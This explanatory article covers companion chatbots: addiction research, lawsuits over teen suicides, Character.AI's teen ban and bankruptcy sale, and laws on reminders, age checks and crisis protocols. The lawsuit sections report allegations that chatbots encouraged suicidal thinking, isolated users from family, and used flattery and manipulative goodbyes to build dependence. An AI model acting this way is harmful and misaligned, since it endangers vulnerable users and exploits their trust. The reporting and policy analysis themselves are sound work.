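Mood modification was the most common sign across the roles. Conflict, which the researchers call "life disruption", appeared in 25% of interactions with a coach, 19% with a guardian and 17% with a friend. The high figure for coaches is surprising because public worry centres on romantic companions. One possible explanation is that people who ask a chatbot for coaching may already be struggling at work or at home, and may be quicker to notice a missed goal.

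The method probably overcounts addiction. In one post, a user who had sent her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito described "blushing and squirming" and being distracted at work. The researchers count this as both mood modification and salience, although people in new relationships often behave the same way. They also relabel tolerance as "attachment to chatbot", so they could count attachment as a sign of addiction even in a user who fully controls her use.

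When human annotators checked a sample of 40 interactions, the model's labels for addiction signs were 80% accurate. Some roles are also rare, such as soulmates, which made up 1.76% of the interactions, or about 144, so a few prolific posters could shift that role's results. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the signs are not diagnoses, and that people with extreme experiences may be more likely to post. The study helps describe what problematic use looks like, but it doesn't show what share of users have a problem.

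### Replies in a crisis

Audits have found that companion apps often respond badly to messages about depression and self-harm. Audits are better evidence in one respect, because the researchers know exactly what the app wrote and can send the same message to every app. But they don't learn what a bad reply does to a person who is really in danger.

An audit that uses only one message can also miss failures that develop over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked less reliably in long conversations than in short ones. Kwok and colleagues found that models answered differently depending on what a user had confided earlier.

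In December 2025 a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Character.AI, Replika and ten other companies. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they asked for safety testing, recall procedures, clear warnings and a commitment to changes by 16 January 2026. Recalling a companion would take it away from people who are attached to it.

### What the lawsuits allege

In the first prominent death case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship and encouraged him to act on his suicidal thoughts. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and those of several other families. No court therefore decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death, though some commentaries, including *Uses and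 Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), state the allegation as fact.

Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, accusing it of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. It was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The company has since filed for bankruptcy, which halts most private lawsuits against it. States can generally still enforce their consumer-protection laws, but Kentucky would have to compete with other creditors for any money it won.

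Most of the pending cases concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Their claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert an emergency contact, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

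OpenAI faced thirteen new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent, and that users can easily get around some of its safeguards. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims. The eight state complaints from October share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent investigations.

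One of the private plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide. Habib told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The count doesn't show whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept returning to the theme, but the full conversations could.

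The Habib case is one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One judge handles the early stages of coordinated cases together. In early December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over a mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI may make a similar argument in suicide cases, but it would be harder to claim that it could not have known of the danger if the user had told ChatGPT that he was thinking of suicide.

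Legal complaints give one side's account, but they sometimes quote months of private conversation that researchers could not otherwise see. Lindahl describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is therefore studying court documents to trace how people's relationships with chatbots changed before a serious incident.

The cases are chosen for their severity, so they can show how a conversation went wrong but not how often that happens. They also can't easily show what would have happened without the chatbot. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes, and some of them will have written to it that week. To measure a chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't confide in one. A court considers only whether a particular product contributed to a particular death, and it can examine the conversations to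 decide.

### The end of teenage chat on Character.AI, and the sale

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first capped their chats at two hours a day, then stopped them on 25 November. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and described them as more conservative than those of its peers, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

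Character.ai's business continued to struggle after the restrictions. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, left in September 2026 to become Disney's chief technology officer (*The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom*, 2026). On 12 October the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company reorganise or sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The app stayed online, but the company warned that it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. For the next seven weeks, users couldn't know whether their characters would still be available at the end of the year.

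Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the first bidder for the platform, offered $10 million in cash. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the bidder's owners had incorporated it one day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. The judge approved the company as lead bidder only after the backer was identified as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

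The bidder's purchase would have included users' private conversations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that, under the original terms, the chats would move without further consent from users, and promises about their privacy would end when the sale closed. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They pointed out that the data came from more than 21 million US accounts and included risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users. They argued that state law barred the sale of such information, and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards in companion-chatbot laws. At their urging, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine the sale's effects on privacy.

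Smirks and Pangs won the December auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid of over $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to use some of the technology. Neither deal was final in early December. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.

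If about 19 million US accounts belong to adults, the winning bid is less than $2 per account, even if the buyer is paying nothing for the brand, the software or users abroad. One month's subscription costs $9.99.

The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. User information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 and the data associated with them will not transfer. This answers part of the states' objection, but probably not all of it. A 19-year-old who confided in a character at 16 now has an adult's account, and the announcement doesn't specify whether the buyer will get the older chats. The accounts and data of children who gave an adult's date of birth may also transfer.

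Deleting a teenager's confessions is the safest way to protect their privacy, but a teenager attached to the companion might want to keep them. Adults who want to leave can export their data, but they would get a transcript, not the model that produced the character's manner. Those who stay will still be able to talk to the companion at any hour, but only as long as someone pays to run it, and the new owner can change its model or price.

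### Which limits apply, and where

Legislators have mostly chosen limits that leave companions available but periodically interrupt the user. The table lists the main ones. SB 243 is the earlier of California's two companion laws.

| Limit | Who requires it | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is not human | New York, for all users | 5 November 2025 |
| | California (SB 243), if a reasonable person could be misled, and for known minors | 1 January 2026 |
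| | European Union (AI Act), unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Repeated notice every three hours | New York, for all users | 5 November 2025 |
| | California (SB 243), for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | 1 January 2026 |
| Protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | New York | 5 November 2025 |
| | California (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 |
| Ban on manipulation | European Union (AI Act), if it is likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
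| | Washington State, for techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a companion | 1 January 2027 |
| No open-ended chat under 18 | Character.AI, by its own decision | 25 November 2025 |

China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules in December 2025. The draft would require companies to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentions suicide. The United Kingdom has no law specifically for companions. The duties to protect children in its Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. The act covers services where users share chatbots they have made, but a companion that talks privately to one person can fall outside it.

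New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the state's law, while an injured user in California can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

### Reminders and breaks

Most users in Liu and colleagues' survey had sessions of half an hour or less, so a reminder every three hours will miss most users. A teenager who opens the app twelve times a day for 20 minutes each time spends four hours on it, but may never see the reminder if each visit counts as a new conversation. OpenAI began showing break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and XiaoIce's designers used a 30-minute timeout years earlier. None of the companion trials described in earlier sections compared participants who got reminders with participants who didn't, so it isn't known whether reminders shorten use or reduce attachment.

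The notice that a companion isn't human could help someone who has come to believe that a chatbot is conscious or has chosen them for a mission, and some of the lawsuits against OpenAI allege delusions. But most attached users already know they are talking to a program, as Weizenbaum's secretary did, so reminding them may change little.

Reminding users that a companion isn't a person may even hurt them. One user whom Agarwal and colleagues quote was anxious when away from an AI boyfriend, and while chatting wrote, "I feel bad because they're fake". That user would learn nothing new from a reminder, and it would interrupt at a painful moment. If people turn to a companion because they have nobody else, the notice also reminds them of that.

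Encouraging users to see other people carries a similar risk. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard, along with prompts to reflect on use. But in one post they analysed, a user describes sharing good news with a companion called Riku, which replied that the user also needed to meet people and tell them about it. "And I was in shock!" the user wrote. The advice was sensible, but it came without warning from a character that until then had offered hugs and goodnight kisses.

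These individual posts can't show that reminders do more harm than good. A fairly cheap trial could settle the question. Researchers would randomly assign regular users to receive a plain notice, a suggestion from the character in its usual voice, or no reminder, then compare time in the app, mood straight after the message, and contact with friends over the following month. They should analyse the most attached users separately, because a notice that mildly annoys most people might seriously upset a few.

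### Caps and age checks

A daily cap limits availability directly. Character.AI introduced a two-hour cap as a step towards its ban, and published no trial of either. A two-hour cap may not prevent attachment, because a warm chatbot produced signs of it in sessions of 5 to 10 minutes in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. A cap might still help a student whose main problem is losing sleep by role-playing until four in the morning.

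Limits for minors only work if companies know which users are minors. SB 243 requires its three-hour reminder only for users the company knows are under 18, which gives companies little reason to find out. Companies can ask for an identity document, which exposes private information, or estimate age from how someone uses the service.

An estimate will make errors in both directions. Take a service with 21 million accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors, and suppose that its software catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. (The error rates are invented.) Then

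minors caught = 0.90 × 2.1 million = 1.89 million

minors missed = 0.10 × 2.1 million = 0.21 million

adults flagged = 0.05 × 18.9 million = 0.945 million.

A third of the people who lose access would be adults, cut off from a companion overnight because of a software error. Some could return after proving their age.

### Goodbyes and crisis protocols

The best-supported limit is a ban on manipulative replies to a goodbye. An experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues in effect tested this limit, and people who received a neutral farewell left sooner than those who received a manipulative one. It is unknown whether a neutral farewell also weakens the bond. The ban is unlikely to hurt attached users because it doesn't interrupt them or take anything away.

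An earlier version of SB 243 would have stopped companies from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, the pattern that keeps gamblers at slot machines, but legislators removed this ban before passing the bill. Washington's law goes further and covers replies that make a minor feel guilty for wanting to leave.

Crisis protocols usually require the chatbot to refer a user to a helpline. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, ChatGPT did so more than 100 times in the months before Raine's death. Referrals may save other people, but that case suggests that repeating them is not enough. From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how many such referrals they made, but the figures will not show whether anyone called.

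The plaintiffs' proposal to end the conversation and alert a contact is stronger, but it would cut people off just after they have told someone, and some would learn not to mention suicide again. Some might also lose help, since a few of the students surveyed about Replika credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. But a chatbot that continues the conversation can make things worse, and a parent who receives an alert can act. Passing the conversation to a trained person, as the Chinese draft proposes, avoids abandoning the user but requires staff whenever the companion is available.

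### What sudden removal does

When Character.AI ended chat for minors, young users filled forums with panic and grief about "losing the only 'person' who listens", according to Psychiatric Times. Replika's users had reacted similarly in 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play. Character.AI announced its ban less than four weeks before it took effect and limited minors to two hours of chat a day in the meantime. This gave teenagers some time to adjust, but few would have found another confidant by then.

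This argument is more about how to remove a companion than whether to. If the chats were harming some teenagers, each month of delay also did harm. A company could give longer notice, let users finish their stories and keep copies, and point them to people who can help. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rules along these lines for all companions, including data portability and a clear way to end the relationship.

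Researchers could still find out what the ban did, because it split users of almost the same age. Those aged 17 lost open-ended chat in November 2025 and those aged 18 kept it. Anyone who was already surveying both groups could estimate

effect of the ban = (change among 17-year-olds) − (change among 18-year-olds).

If loneliness on the short UCLA scale, which runs from 8 to 32, rose by 2 points among the younger users over the following month and by 0.5 among the older ones, the estimated effect would be 1.5 points. Subtracting the older group's change removes influences common to both groups, such as approaching exams. A second survey six months later would show whether the younger group had recovered or had moved to another app.
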